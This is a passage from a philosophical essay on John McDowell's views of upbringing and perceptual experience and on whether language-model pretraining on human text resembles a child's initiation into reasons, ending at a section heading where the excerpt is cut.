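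Children might get the general ability to ask whether something is a good reason from talking and arguing with others, or it might mature by itself while they happen to be talking. McDowell offers no evidence either way. He says he is suspicious of the idea that individuals could know their way around the space of reasons without initiation into a shared language, and his argument supports little more than suspicion. Pietroski also points out that if reason has little to do with tradition, chimpanzees' lack of speech can't show that they lack concepts.

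### Adults who never acquire a language

Tumulty is mainly concerned with what McDowell must say about people whose cognitive impairments are so severe that they never master a language. She imagines a daughter with such an impairment who drags her mother into the room where her brother is misbehaving, and is delighted to get him into trouble. Her relatives will naturally say that she wanted her mother to know what he was doing. Tumulty stipulates that the daughter never learns to treat what she sees as a reason, which could take as little as being able to say "because it looks that way".

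Tumulty concludes that McDowell has to describe this person's perception as he describes an animal's. She is really aware of her brother, not just in the loose sense in which a thermometer "thinks" the room is cold. But the words her family use for her thoughts don't capture how things are from her point of view. McDowell can't treat her perception as something in between, because he rejects the idea that human perception is animal perception with reason added.

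This is hard to accept, and Tumulty tries to soften it. She argues that people who live a human life with others are in some sense in the space of reasons, even if they aren't at home there, and calls them "permanent resident aliens" rather than citizens. She also warns that none of this is about their moral status or what others owe them. She accepts that, on her view, any creature that really lived a human life with citizens would be in the space of reasons too, whether or not it was biologically human. She leaves open how we could tell.

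The suggestion makes McDowell's view more humane without changing what he says about this person's mind, so readers who found that part unacceptable still will. But it separates having a place in people's lives from being able to weigh reasons, which usually go together.

Parroting can be mistaken for speech that expresses thoughts. Tumulty describes a visitor who wonders whether a family overestimates how much one of its members understands. Perhaps she is only parroting, and the others respond so skilfully that her speech seems to express thoughts. Tumulty thinks this doubt makes sense when something particular prompts it, for example if the family member is the only person who can see that a barn is on fire and doesn't realise that the others need telling. But Tumulty agrees with Wittgenstein that it makes no sense to keep doubting when someone speaks and behaves in every way like a person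 who thinks.

### Whether a child can criticise what she was taught

If a child learns from a tradition what counts as a reason, it may seem that she can't find fault with that tradition. *Unbounded Naturalism* makes this charge of conservatism against McDowell. It argues that his *Bildung* trains people in whatever conceptual framework they grow up with and leaves them little room to reflect on it. It also argues that he pays too much attention to having and applying concepts, and too little to revising them and forming new ones.

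McDowell addresses this briefly in *Mind and World*, where he says that each generation can modify the tradition by reflecting on it, and that the obligation to reflect is part of what it inherits. Suppose the girl goes to a school where teachers make left-handed children write with their right hands. The same adults have taught her to ask why, and to complain when something is unfair. She can ask what harm it does to write with the left hand, and if nobody has a good answer, she has used one part of her upbringing to criticise another.

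How well this works depends on what the child was taught, as Giesinger stresses. On McDowell's view, a small child can't yet learn from experience of the world, because experience in his sense requires concepts, so experience can't correct a bad upbringing while it is going on. Giesinger connects this with Meredith Williams's reading of Wittgenstein, on which a child enters a form of life through drill, in which an adult corrects what she does case by case, without explaining or justifying anything. When Giesinger asked him about this view in 2006, McDowell replied by email that he had great sympathy for it. But Giesinger says that drill could apparently shape children in any way, and that McDowell gives no criteria for telling a good upbringing from a bad one.

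David Bakhurst, a philosopher of education who studied with McDowell, mostly avoids the word "training" in *The Formation of Reason* (2011) because it suggests that children passively absorb unthinking routines. He prefers "learning by initiation". He argues that people become free by acquiring a second nature, since it enables them to make up their own minds. He reads McDowell's picture of a mature person as partly an ideal, not only a description of what upbringings do.

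Bakhurst's reading is a good answer to the charge that initiation rules out criticism. Someone who absorbed all her community's opinions but could never ask whether any of them was right would not have completed an initiation in McDowell's sense. Giesinger's complaint is harder to answer. People raised in a tradition may be taught to ask why about some subjects and punished for asking about others, and McDowell can only say that they must do their best with what they have. This is probably true of the human situation, but it gives parents and teachers very little guidance.

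### Five conditions for an initiation

McDowell doesn't list what a creature needs for initiation to succeed. The list below combines his remarks with Sellars's account of training. Neither states it in this form, and they would disagree about parts of it.

1. The learner takes in a tradition. She acquires from other people a large body of connections between one thing and another, such as the connection between a cough and staying at home, which she couldn't have worked out alone.
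2. Other people correct her, and they treat what she says as right or wrong. Changing her behaviour isn't enough, since a rough sea also changes how a sailor walks. The people who correct her must understand the rule, and in time she must be able to apply it to herself and to others.
3. She comes to grasp reasons *as* reasons. She can say what supports a claim, notice when the support fails, change her mind because of it, and ask whether something that people around her treat as a reason really is one.
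4. She is open to the world, so that the tomato she sees, and not only what people say about tomatoes, can count for or against what she thinks. Sellars and McDowell disagree about how seeing could do this.
5. She is a living creature before the upbringing starts, with needs and with responses that adults can work on, like the infant who reaches for the red block.

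## Why concepts need perceptual openness to the world

Other people can teach a child what cups are for, but they can't tell her where every cup is, and for that she has to look. Suppose the woman who shut the window thinks she left her cup by the sink. She goes into the kitchen, sees it on the table and changes her mind. It seems obvious that seeing the cup gave her a reason to do so. In Lectures I and II of *Mind and World*, McDowell argues that the usual philosophical accounts of experience make this impossible to understand, and that if they were true she couldn't even have had a mistaken thought about the cup. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

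1. A thought is about the world only if the way the world is can count for or against it.
2. The world can count for or against a person's thoughts only through her experience, so her experience must be able to justify or correct what she thinks.
3. Only something with conceptual content can justify or correct a thought.
4. Therefore experience has conceptual content.

An experience has conceptual content if it presents something that whoever has it could also judge to be true, for instance that a cup is on a table.

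Hardly anyone denies premise 1, since a thought that nothing in the kitchen could make wrong would not be a thought about where the cup is. The cup's position can make the woman's thought false even if she never leaves her chair, but premise 2 also requires that the world be able to give *her* a reason to think again. Davidson and Brandom both reject premise 2. Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher whose main book McDowell edited after his death, rejects premise 3. If any of the three is right, a machine might be able to think about cups without meeting all of McDowell's requirements.

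### The Myth of the Given

Many empiricists have held that knowledge rests on bare sensations, which need no support from anything else. Sellars noticed that philosophers who said this tended to make three claims that can't all be true:

- Having a sensation of red is already a way of knowing that something is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to have sensations.
- People have to learn how to know that something is red, because this involves sorting things into kinds.

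Sellars rejects the claim that having a sensation is a way of knowing something. If it were, nobody would have to learn how to know that something is red, because nobody has to learn to have sensations. A newborn baby may have a sensation of red without knowing that anything is red.

A bare sensation doesn't present anything as being so. If light from the cup only produced a whitish, roundish sensation in the woman, that sensation wouldn't favour "my cup is on the table" over "somebody has painted a white circle on the table", or over no belief at all. McDowell rejects the view that such a sensation justifies her belief that the cup is on the table, and calls it the Myth of the Given.

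A defender could reply that such sensations usually occur when a cup is nearby, which makes them good evidence of cups. In the lecture that Willaschek published, McDowell answers this by comparing a bare sensation to a dent in a wax tablet. Someone who examines a dent may work out what made it, as a geologist can tell from a footprint in rock that a dinosaur passed. But the geologist's reason is a fact she has noticed and thought about, that there is a footprint of a certain shape. The woman could also reason from facts about her sensations if she had studied them, but then her reason would be something she thinks, not the sensation.

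McDowell says the Given offers us an excuse where we wanted a justification. Suppose a court has banned a man from a town and a tornado drops him there. Nobody can blame him for being in the town, but he has no good reason to be there. Likewise, if a sensation forced a belief on someone, we couldn't blame them for the belief, but they would have no reason for it.

### Davidson's coherentism

Davidson agreed that bare sensations can't justify anything, and in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983) he concluded that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". In his view, light from the cup causes the woman to believe that the cup is on the table. This conflicts with her belief that it is by the sink. She also believes that her eyes are good and her memory is poor, so she gives up the belief about the sink. Her reasons are all beliefs, and the cup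 only causes one of them.

McDowell objects that nothing outside the woman's thinking then counts for or against it. Her beliefs may fit together perfectly, but it is hard to see what makes them beliefs about cups and tables rather than moves in a game she plays by herself. He calls this "frictionless spinning in a void".

Davidson thought he could explain what makes a belief a belief about cups. To find out what a stranger believes, we have to begin with what causes her to say what she says. If she says "tasse" whenever someone puts a cup in front of her, we take her to be talking about cups, and it would make no sense to suppose that she has nothing but false beliefs about horses. Davidson concluded that anyone who has beliefs at all must have mostly true ones, and that in the simplest cases they are about whatever regularly causes them.

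McDowell does not find this reassuring. He considers a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat and feed with signals from a computer. According to Davidson's followers, such a brain would have mostly true beliefs about the electronic events around it. McDowell says this answer makes us unsure what we believe, when the worry was whether our beliefs are in touch with the world. Pietroski defends Davidson by arguing that truth is itself a relation between thoughts and the world, so anyone who accepts Davidson's theory of meaning, and with it the conclusion that beliefs are mostly true, has no obvious reason to go on worrying that thought is out of touch with the world.

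Pietroski's defence seems right as far as it goes. If causes can settle what our beliefs are about, then thoughts can be about the world without experience justifying them, and premise 2 is false. McDowell's better point against Davidson is that premise 2 is very attractive and Davidson doesn't explain why. McDowell says in his Münster lecture that Davidson simply tells people to stop believing it. McDowell can trace the opposing idea, that experience can't justify anything, to the assumption that whatever is natural belongs to the realm of law. This diagnoses the confusion well, but Davidson's view could still be true.

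### How concepts are at work in seeing

On McDowell's own picture, the woman sees *that the cup is on the table*. What she sees is the same thing she would judge to be so if she made up her mind, and it conflicts with her belief about the sink as any judgement would. But she didn't decide to see it. McDowell distinguishes exercising a conceptual capacity from its "actualization", his word for any occasion when the capacity is at work. The woman exercises her concepts of a cup and a table when she judges or wonders. She exercises them even when she daydreams, since she could be criticised for daydreaming when she ought to be working. When she looks at the table, what is there sets the same capacities to work, whether she likes it or not. In *Mind and World*, McDowell describes this as finding ourselves "saddled with content".

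In Willaschek's volume, Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter compares this to a film hero who has practised martial arts for so long that the mere presence of a villain sets off his blows. Reading may be a closer comparison. Someone who has learned to read English can't look at a large "stop" sign and see only shapes. She can use her ability as she pleases when she writes a letter, but she reads the sign whether or not she chooses to.

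McDowell also holds that in an experience our concepts are combined as they would be in a judgement. He takes this idea from Peter Geach, who compared judging to putting words together in a sentence. "The white cup is on the brown table" and "The brown cup is on the white table" contain the same words but mean different things because the words are combined differently. Likewise, seeing a white cup on a brown table involves the same concepts as seeing a brown cup on a white one, combined differently.

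Even so, we do not have to believe what we see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length have arrowheads pointing inwards on one and outwards on the other, and one line looks longer, even to people who have measured both. They can reject what the experience presents because it is something that could be true or false. An experience is therefore not a belief, although McDowell thinks it can justify one.

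However, conceptual content can't fully explain why experience justifies beliefs. The woman could idly imagine that her cup is on the table, using the same concepts in the same combination, and this would give her no reason to look there. Seeing the cup justifies her belief because it makes the fact that the cup is on the table available to her. McDowell makes this point at Münster, describing experience "at its best" as making facts available to someone who is making up her mind.

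This can sound like the old empiricist idea that knowledge rests on foundations, and Michael Williams accused McDowell of foundationalism in a study of *Mind and World*. McDowell replied that Sellars never objected to ending a justification with an observation. If somebody asks the woman how she knows where the cup is, she can answer "I can see it" and stop there. Sellars objected only to the idea that she could know this without knowing anything else, as he did in the case of Jones.

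Sellars and McDowell agree that seeing involves concepts, but they disagree about sensations. Sellars said that an experience "contains" a claim, which the thing we see draws out of us. But he believed that there must also be sensations without conceptual form, to guide our concepts from outside. McDowell thinks that the cup itself can guide the woman's concepts, and that nothing else has to stand between it and her.

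Lecture II, *The Unboundedness of the Conceptual*, answers the suspicion that perceptual openness turns the world into something made of thoughts. The word "thought" can mean an act of thinking or what someone thinks. Someone can think that a cup is on the table, and if she is right, what she thinks is a fact. It would have been a fact even if nobody had ever thought it. So the world is within what can be thought, but it doesn't depend on anyone's thinking.

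This view faces a difficulty because McDowell follows the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that what we think depends on how we think of a thing. The woman may think of the cup as the one with the chip or as the one her sister gave her. These are different thoughts, yet only one fact about the cup seems to make both true. McDowell can say that facts are as finely divided as thoughts, and that the thoughts have the cup itself in common. This is consistent, but it fits less well with the simple idea that seeing puts us in contact with the world itself.

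### Why illusions do not close us off from the world

Suppose a woman sees a cup on a table. If the table had been empty and she had seen the reflection of a cup on a shelf instead, she would not have noticed any difference. Many philosophers have concluded that even when the cup is on the table, her experience must be one she could have had in front of an empty table. If they are right, the fact that the cup is there is never available to her, and she always has to infer how things are from how they appear.

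McDowell rejects this step. In "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge" (1982), he says that when it appears to someone that things are a certain way, either she is perceiving the fact itself or she merely seems to be. Philosophers call this view disjunctivism because of its "either/or" form. It allows that the woman can't tell the two situations apart, but denies that she has the same reason in both. When the cup is there, her reason is that she sees that it is there, which she couldn't have seen if the table had been empty. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had similarly argued that although a piece of soap may look exactly like a lemon, this doesn't show that anyone who picks up a lemon is really holding something that is neither lemon nor soap.

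McDowell holds that seeing where things are is a fallible ability like any other. A basketball player who misses one free throw in ten still scores the other nine, and her misses don't show that she only ever throws the ball towards the basket. Similarly, the woman's mistakes about reflections don't show that she only ever has an appearance of a cup. This is his answer to the obvious complaint that a reason is not much use to her if she can't tell that she has it.

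This removes one argument for thinking that facts are always out of reach, which is all McDowell's view of experience needs. It won't persuade someone who thinks that people must always be able to recognise their reasons. It also doesn't prove to a sceptic that the woman isn't looking at a reflection now, and McDowell doesn't claim that it does.

### Brandom and the parrot

Brandom agrees with McDowell that the woman is right to say the cup is on the table only if it is there. He denies that we have to mention her experience to explain this. In a passage McDowell quotes at Münster, Brandom says that the stimulation of her senses causes her judgement, while the fact makes it correct. He asks why McDowell insists on adding an internal experience that both causes the judgement and makes it correct.

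Brandom's account of observation has two parts. The first is a reliable tendency to respond differently to different things. Iron has such a tendency, since it reliably rusts in wet air and not in dry air, but nobody thinks it classifies the air as wet. The second is mastery of inferences, which Sellars called moves within language. According to Brandom, anyone who calls a ball red commits herself to whatever follows from that, and others can ask what entitles her to say it. A parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red may do as well as a five-year-old with tomatoes and post boxes, but on this account only the child is observing, because the parrot has mastered no such inferences.

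Brandom's account implies that we can learn to observe all sorts of things. A physicist sees a hooked trail of vapour in a laboratory chamber and says at once "There's a mu meson", a kind of particle too small to see. If she has learned to respond this way reliably, and she understands what follows from there being a mu meson, then on Brandom's view she has observed one. If a colleague challenges her, she can fall back on a safer claim, such as that there is a hooked trail.

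McDowell replies that Brandom has misunderstood what he means by an experience. He traces this to the assumption that whatever happens in the mind happens inside the person, so that an experience must be a thing in her head between her and the cup. For McDowell, when all goes well, having the experience is having the fact available. He accepts that the fact lies behind her judgement and makes it correct, but says it can guide her in making up her mind only if it is available to her.

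Brandom and McDowell can disagree about blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say that they see nothing in some area, yet guess far better than chance what is there. Suppose a woman with blindsight becomes perfectly reliable about cups, knows that she is reliable, and says "The cup is on the table" without hesitating. Brandom has no obvious reason to deny that she observes the cup. McDowell can say that the cup is not in view for her, and that she is trusting a hunch that she has good reason to trust. He seems right that she is missing something that the rest of us have. But her thought is surely about the cup, and it would have been wrong if the cup had been by the sink. If the argument is about what it takes to have thoughts about the world, Brandom's account handles this case rather well, although McDowell could say that she owes her concepts to her other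 senses, which worked normally as she grew up.

### Evans and the 2008 revision

Evans thinks that experience can justify beliefs without concepts. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he says that perception gives us information with no conceptual content, and that we bring in concepts when we judge. On this view, the woman's experience represents something of a certain shape and shade at a certain distance before she thinks of it as a cup. Her experience differs from the bare sensation of the Myth of the Given because it represents the world, and may do so wrongly. In *The Myth of the Given and the Grip of the Given*, Hanna describes this position, non-conceptualism, as the thesis that not all mental content is conceptual.

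Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Someone can see that a cup is a slightly different white from its saucer without having names for the two whites. McDowell answers in Lecture III of *Mind and World* that she can think "that shade" while looking at it, and that this expresses a concept provided she can still recognise the shade for at least a short time afterwards. Sean Kelly objected that people can often see a difference between two shades side by side but fail to pick out the right one a moment later. If so, they see more shades than they have concepts for, even by McDowell's standard.

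Evans can also easily explain what the woman shares with her cat. Both take in information about the table, and she can think about it as well. McDowell replies, in a passage of *Mind and World* that *Cogito and Homo sapiens* quotes, that nothing obliges us to divide human perception this way. He lets psychologists speak of states inside us that have no conceptual content but help cause our experiences. He objects only to treating such states as reasons, because a reason the woman can't use in her thinking isn't *her* reason for anything.

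This reply depends on what someone needs in order to use something as a reason. A photograph of the kitchen contains no words or concepts, but it would support the claim that the cup is on the table at least as well as a sentence would. However, it gives a reason only to someone who can see what it shows. McDowell would say that she needs concepts to see this, while Evans could say that she needs them only to make a judgment about it.

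McDowell later moved some way towards his critics. *McDowell and the Propositionality of Perceptual Content Thesis* points out that his earlier view can seem puzzling, since most people would say they see things, such as a desk and its colour, rather than that something is so. Charles Travis had also argued that how things look doesn't amount to any particular claim about them. In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell gave up the assumptions that an experience has the kind of content a judgement has, which a whole sentence would express, and that an experience has to include everything it allows someone to know without inference.

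Suppose a guest looks at the table alongside the woman, and she knows at once that the cup is hers but he doesn't. On McDowell's old view, "her cup" would have had to be part of what she saw and not of what he saw. On his new view, the cup may look the same to both of them, with the same shape, colour and place on the table, but she can recognise it as hers. McDowell calls what they have in common "intuitional content". He thinks it is still conceptual because each of them could pick out any feature of what they see, such as the curve of the handle, and make a judgement about it.

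This is a more believable account of seeing, but it makes premise 3 harder to defend. It was easy to understand how an experience could justify a belief when both had the form "the cup is on the table". It is less clear how an experience not yet in that form could do so. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) argues that McDowell should have kept his first view, and Browning (2019), in *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition*, criticises the new kind of content too. *Intuitional Content or Avoiding the Myth of the Given* objects that the new kind of content commits McDowell to a fixed stock of basic concepts for simple objects and their properties, which no discovery could lead us to revise. If that is right, the commitment conflicts with his claim in *Mind and World* that thinkers are always obliged to reflect on the concepts they use.

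### Whether every thinker has to perceive

McDowell writes about human beings, nearly all of whom can see, hear or feel something, so he doesn't need to ask whether his argument applies to each thinker separately. The argument could mean that nobody can think about the world without perceiving it, or only that there would be no thoughts about the world if thinkers in general didn't perceive it. The second reading would allow for a thinker who can't perceive the world but relies on others who can.

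A man who has been blind from birth can know that tomatoes are red, infer that they aren't green, and correct a child who says they are blue. So a thinker doesn't have to be able to perceive everything he has a concept of. But the blind man still relied on perception to learn about tomatoes, because he heard about them or read about them in braille. McDowell argues in "Knowledge by Hearsay" (1993) that we can know something because a person who knows it has told us, and we ordinarily have to hear what we are told. A thinker also doesn't have to be perceiving now. If illness took away all of a woman's senses, she could presumably still wonder whether her cup was on the table. It is harder to say whether a thinker who had never perceived anything could have concepts, and we have no human example to consult, since nobody could bring up such a child.

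Some of what McDowell says suggests that such a thinker is impossible. Premise 2 is about a person's own experience, and he said at Münster that facts must be available to the very people who make the judgements. If only the woman's husband sees the cup, the fact that it is on the table is directly available to him but not to her.

But McDowell required experience because something outside a person's thinking must be able to count against it. The husband's remark, "It isn't by the sink, I've just seen it on the table", can do that, and he makes it because he has seen the cup. Nothing in Lectures I and II shows that the last step has to go through the thinker's own eyes or ears. To show this, McDowell would need a further premise, for example that nobody could understand a report about a cup without ever having perceived anything. That is very plausible of human beings, but he gives no argument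 for it.

His rivals don't settle the matter either. Davidson says in his essay on coherence that by beliefs he means states of people who have sense organs, which rules out the exception without arguing against it. Brandom's account requires some speakers to respond reliably to cups, because otherwise "cup" would not be a word for something we can observe, but it may not require every speaker to do so. If a text-only model is a thinker at all, it is an exception of this kind, because it has only what people have written.

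## Pretraining on human text compared with a child's upbringing

A child learns her first language from a few people who talk about the things around her and answer when she talks. A text-only model learns from an enormous amount of writing, through a procedure that adjusts its parameters. Whether this could achieve any of what an upbringing does depends partly on how the procedure works.

### How pretraining works

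Suppose that one of the texts contains the sentence "The streets are wet, so it has probably rained." Pretraining uses it in four steps.

1. A program divides the text into tokens from a fixed list, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word is one token, and a rare word is several.
2. The model takes in the tokens up to some point, here "The streets are wet, so it has probably", and gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. It may give "rained" 0.6, "been" 0.1 and "Tuesday" almost nothing.
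3. The program checks which token comes next in the text, which is "rained". It then calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to this token. A probability of 0.6 costs 0.51. If the model had given "rained" only 0.05, the loss would have been 3.0, the same as for a blind choice among twenty tokens.
4. For each parameter, the program works out whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the loss, and changes the parameter by a tiny amount in that direction.

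The program makes a prediction at every position in the text and averages the losses:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability for that token given the earlier ones. The sum runs over all positions. In practice, the program averages over many texts before each parameter update.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, give the same formula and note that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token that comes next. The parameters start out random. If the model treated 50,000 tokens as equally likely, its loss on "rained" would be 10.8. Bad predictions change the model more than good ones because the push towards "rained" is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gave it, which is 0.95 in the bad case above and 0.4 in the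 good one.

During pretraining, the model's predictions don't affect the text it receives next. If the next word in the text is "rained" but the model favours "snowed", it still makes its following prediction from the text with "rained". Nobody replies to the model, whereas a girl who says that it has probably snowed may be told that it's July.

### How much a child hears

According to Rothschild (2025) in *Language and Thought*, high-performing models train on trillions of tokens, and a word comes to between one and three tokens. A child who hears 15,000 words a day, which is only a rough guess, will have heard about 100 million by the time she is eighteen. At two tokens a word, a trillion tokens is 500 billion words, or about 5,000 such childhoods, and ten trillion tokens is about 50,000.

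The comparison comes out differently if we count data instead of words. Rothschild points out that thirty seconds of a very poor video call takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* about 3. Even if the girl's eyesight were no better than that video, she would take in more data in a minute of looking round the kitchen than in reading the whole novel. But hardly any of what she saw would be worth mentioning. When people describe a situation, they mention only what matters to them, and Rothschild thinks this is why a program can learn so much by predicting text and so much less by predicting video.

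McDowell's view doesn't specify how many words an initiation takes, so the difference in scale doesn't settle anything by itself. Gomes and Shyam mention experiments in which small models learned grammar efficiently from the kind of speech adults address to children, though it is still unclear whether they can match children. The difference in scale does suggest that the two kinds of learner learn the word "red" in different ways. The girl's father held up a red brick because he wanted her to learn the word, whereas the model has to work out what "red" excludes from a great many sentences written for other purposes.

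### The argument from the stored tradition

McDowell calls a language a store of wisdom about what is a reason for what. He wasn't talking about machines, but his remark suggests an argument that pretraining could be a large part of an initiation into the space of reasons.

If people's language contains this store of knowledge about what is a reason for what, their writing must contain a lot of it, in phrases like "so", "because", "unless" and "that doesn't follow", and in legal appeals, reviews and letters of complaint. To predict such writing well, a model has to give high probabilities to the conclusions that the reasons support. After "The streets are wet, so it has probably", grammar allows "snored" as well as "rained", but "rained" is the better prediction because wet streets are a reason to think it has rained. If the text had already mentioned that the roofs were dry and that a man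 from the water company was lifting a manhole cover, a good model would have to move most of its probability from rain to a burst pipe. So a model that keeps reducing its loss on passages like these must learn what supports what, and what removes the support. This is much of what a child learns along with the word "cough".

Pierre-Normand, a poster on the online discussion site The Philosophy Forum, has applied McDowell's ideas to language models. Pierre-Normand (2025), in *How LLM-based chatbots work*, says that pretraining "really does induct an LLM into many forms of linguistic life", including the norms of giving and asking for reasons. In another thread, he compares this with the way people enter a common form of life by learning shared linguistic practices. But he thinks models differ from us because their second nature "floats", with no living body, with senses and needs, underneath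 it.

Pierre-Normand also passes on an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model processes a detective story up to the point where the detective is about to name the murderer. To give the right name a high probability, it has to separate real clues from false ones and keep track of what each character knows and wants. Another forum member objected that the model only has to predict the author's habits, which is a fair point if the author always makes the doctor the murderer. Pierre-Normand answered that a model might also explain how the clues fit together, in which case it would have picked up the habit of writing stories that make sense. He doubts that anyone could have that habit without understanding stories. The example is hypothetical, but he says that even naming the murderer in 10 to 20 per cent of genuinely new stories, with a plausible explanation, would be hard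 to explain by surface patterns.

*Modelling Language* (2024) argues that engineers aim to build models that predict what someone *could* write in a language. This is a reply to the suspicion that a model has simply memorised its texts, and in particular to the computer scientist Csaba Veres's claim that language models are models of a collection of texts and not of a language. The paper answers that Veres's claim misdescribes how engineers build the models. They test a model's predictions on text held back from training, and they use techniques such as weight decay, which keeps the parameters small and so discourages the model from fitting its training texts too closely.

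A language model is unlike Blockhead, a machine that the American philosopher Ned Block imagined, which looks up all its answers in a list. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Rothschild adds that even choosing a suitable passage to copy would require difficult inference, unless the question and answer already appeared together in the training data.

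Rothschild takes the success of these models as proof that exposure to text alone can produce significant cognitive abilities. In 2024 he asked GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the table would tilt and the roll would move towards the lower side. He claims that no AI system without extensive training on language can reason across so many subjects.

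Pietroski suggests that children's ability to weigh reasons might mature as their bodies do, with talk serving only as food. A language model has no such inborn ability, so if it draws sensible conclusions about tables and coughs, it must have got most of what it needs from people's writing. The evidence from GPT-4o is good but imperfect, because engineers had also trained the model on ratings and images. Rothschild leaves open how far language shapes *human* reasoning.

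A weaker step than any of these is the inference from a model's low loss to how much of the store it has absorbed. A model can reduce its loss a great deal without learning much about reasons, since grammar and topic are enough to predict most tokens. Gomes and Shyam note that larger models trained on more data reliably have lower losses on new text, but that we can't easily infer from this how well they will do on tests of reasoning. Even a model that had absorbed the whole store would have learned only what people treat as reasons. The girl starts there too, because she has only the people around her to go on, but she later asks whether the reasons they accept are good ones.

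### Whether its role in reasoning gives a word its meaning

According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from its place in our reasoning. On this view, people mean red by "red" because they conclude that red things have a colour, refuse to call them green all over, and so on. If the view is right, a model that has learned a word's place in our reasoning has learned what the word means.

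Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended language models in 2022 by arguing that words for things we can't point at get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, as Millière and Buckner report. People can understand "perpetual motion machine" although none has ever existed, and it isn't clear what one would point at to explain "justice". Because writers use these concepts, their texts contain a lot of evidence of the relations, and a model can learn them without contact with the things themselves.

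This is close to what Sellars says about moves within a language, but he also thought that a speaker needs moves into it and out of it. Block, whose version of conceptual role semantics Piantadosi and Hill draw on, similarly required roles to connect what a creature senses with what it does. Millière and Buckner also mention a problem that has nothing to do with machines. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, then anyone who learns that coughs spread changes what they mean by "cough".

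Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the word "and" to argue against the view. Logic has two basic rules for "and": from two statements you may infer their conjunction, and from the conjunction you may infer either statement. Suppose a model always conforms to these rules. An AND gate, an electrical component that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, has the same structure, but nobody thinks it means "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the rules give "and" its meaning only if the statements it joins already express something true or false.

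They argue separately that a model's statements have no meaning of their own, because the model has no intentions. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she believes it is an animal, she has said that an animal is stuck there, even if everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think a model has nothing like Sita's belief, so nothing determines which of the two its sentence is about. We supply a meaning ourselves, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out the same words.

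The AND gate is a good objection to the view that a pattern as simple as this one is enough for meaning. But a defender of conceptual roles can appeal to the whole network of connections. A gate has nothing like the links between one sense of "bat" and caves, wings and dusk, or between the other sense and innings and willow. If the model adds that the bat flew off when someone opened the window, this seems to settle which kind it was. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that we are still choosing the reading that is most useful to us. They and the defender then disagree about whether what a model says next can commit it to one reading, or whether only a speaker with intentions can be committed. If Sita says it was an animal, other people can hold her to that.

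Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend Brandom's theory of meaning for language models over theories that explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true. They say that truth, for a model, is relative to its training data, so truth-based theories would counterintuitively imply that models generate meaningless language. They also favor Brandom's theory because it lets them stay neutral about whether models have minds.

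This argument assumes that what models write is meaningful and relies on a theory of meaning chosen to fit, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that assumption. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's philosophy and the way models process language, and say that their claims need more empirical support. They also propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus. McDowell could not accept this about human speakers, since he thinks that someone who calls a lime red is mistaken, whatever the majority says.

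Brandom also uses the word "role" differently from conceptual role theorists like Piantadosi and Hill. They mean a pattern of relations among concepts, which a program might detect from the outside. For Brandom, a role depends on commitments and entitlements, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that on his account even understanding an assertion means keeping track of these. Millière and Buckner consider it unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to roles in a sense that includes this "normative force", or only simulate them. Pretraining by itself gives little reason to think they amount to such roles. A mention of wet streets makes "rained" probable in people's writing, but someone who says that it has rained can also be wrong, and the pretraining loss doesn't measure whether they are.

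### Errors in the training text

The training loss compares a model's prediction with what somebody wrote next, not with what they ought to have written. A medical book from 1600 might contain the sentence "He coughs, so he has too much phlegm." When a model is trained on that sentence, the target after "too much" is "phlegm".

Suppose a hundred texts contain the same sentence about a patient, except for its last word. In seventy of them the last word names a mistaken cause, in thirty it names the true one, and nothing earlier distinguishes the texts. A model that gives the mistaken word a probability of 0.7 and the true word 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.01 and 0.99 has an average loss of 3.23. Pretraining would change the second model until it resembled the first.

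The earlier part of a text usually shows which kind of text it is. Old spelling, for example, identifies a book from 1600, and a good model predicts that it will give a different cause for a cough than a modern textbook would. To do this, the model has to learn both what physicians believed about phlegm and what actually causes coughs, which is more than most children learn. But pretraining treats these as regularities in two kinds of text, and nothing in the procedure marks one as knowledge and the other as a mistake.

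Children also learn errors, such as that going out with wet hair gives you a cold. But people who inherit a tradition also inherit an obligation to reflect on it, as McDowell says, and their writing contains the results of that reflection, including retractions, court judgments that overturn earlier ones, histories of medicine that explain what was wrong with the theory of phlegm, and online arguments in which someone sometimes concedes. A model can't predict this writing well without learning what people say when a reason fails.

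This is a good reply to the charge that a model learns only what most people say, but it doesn't make pretraining the same as being corrected. When the girl's father tells her that the thing she called red is an orange, she stops calling it red. If a story in the training data contains the same conversation, pretraining makes the model better at predicting both the father's "No, it's an orange" and the girl's mistake. So the model learns how people correct one another without being corrected itself.

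This overstates the difference. After her father's remark, the girl in the story will probably call the next orange an orange, and a good model predicts this. So a correction early in a text changes what the model predicts later in the text, in roughly the way it would change a sensible person's mind. But this effect ends with the text. Training on the text may then change the model's parameters slightly, but only in the direction that makes the whole text more probable, including the mistake.

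### Writing as one part of using language

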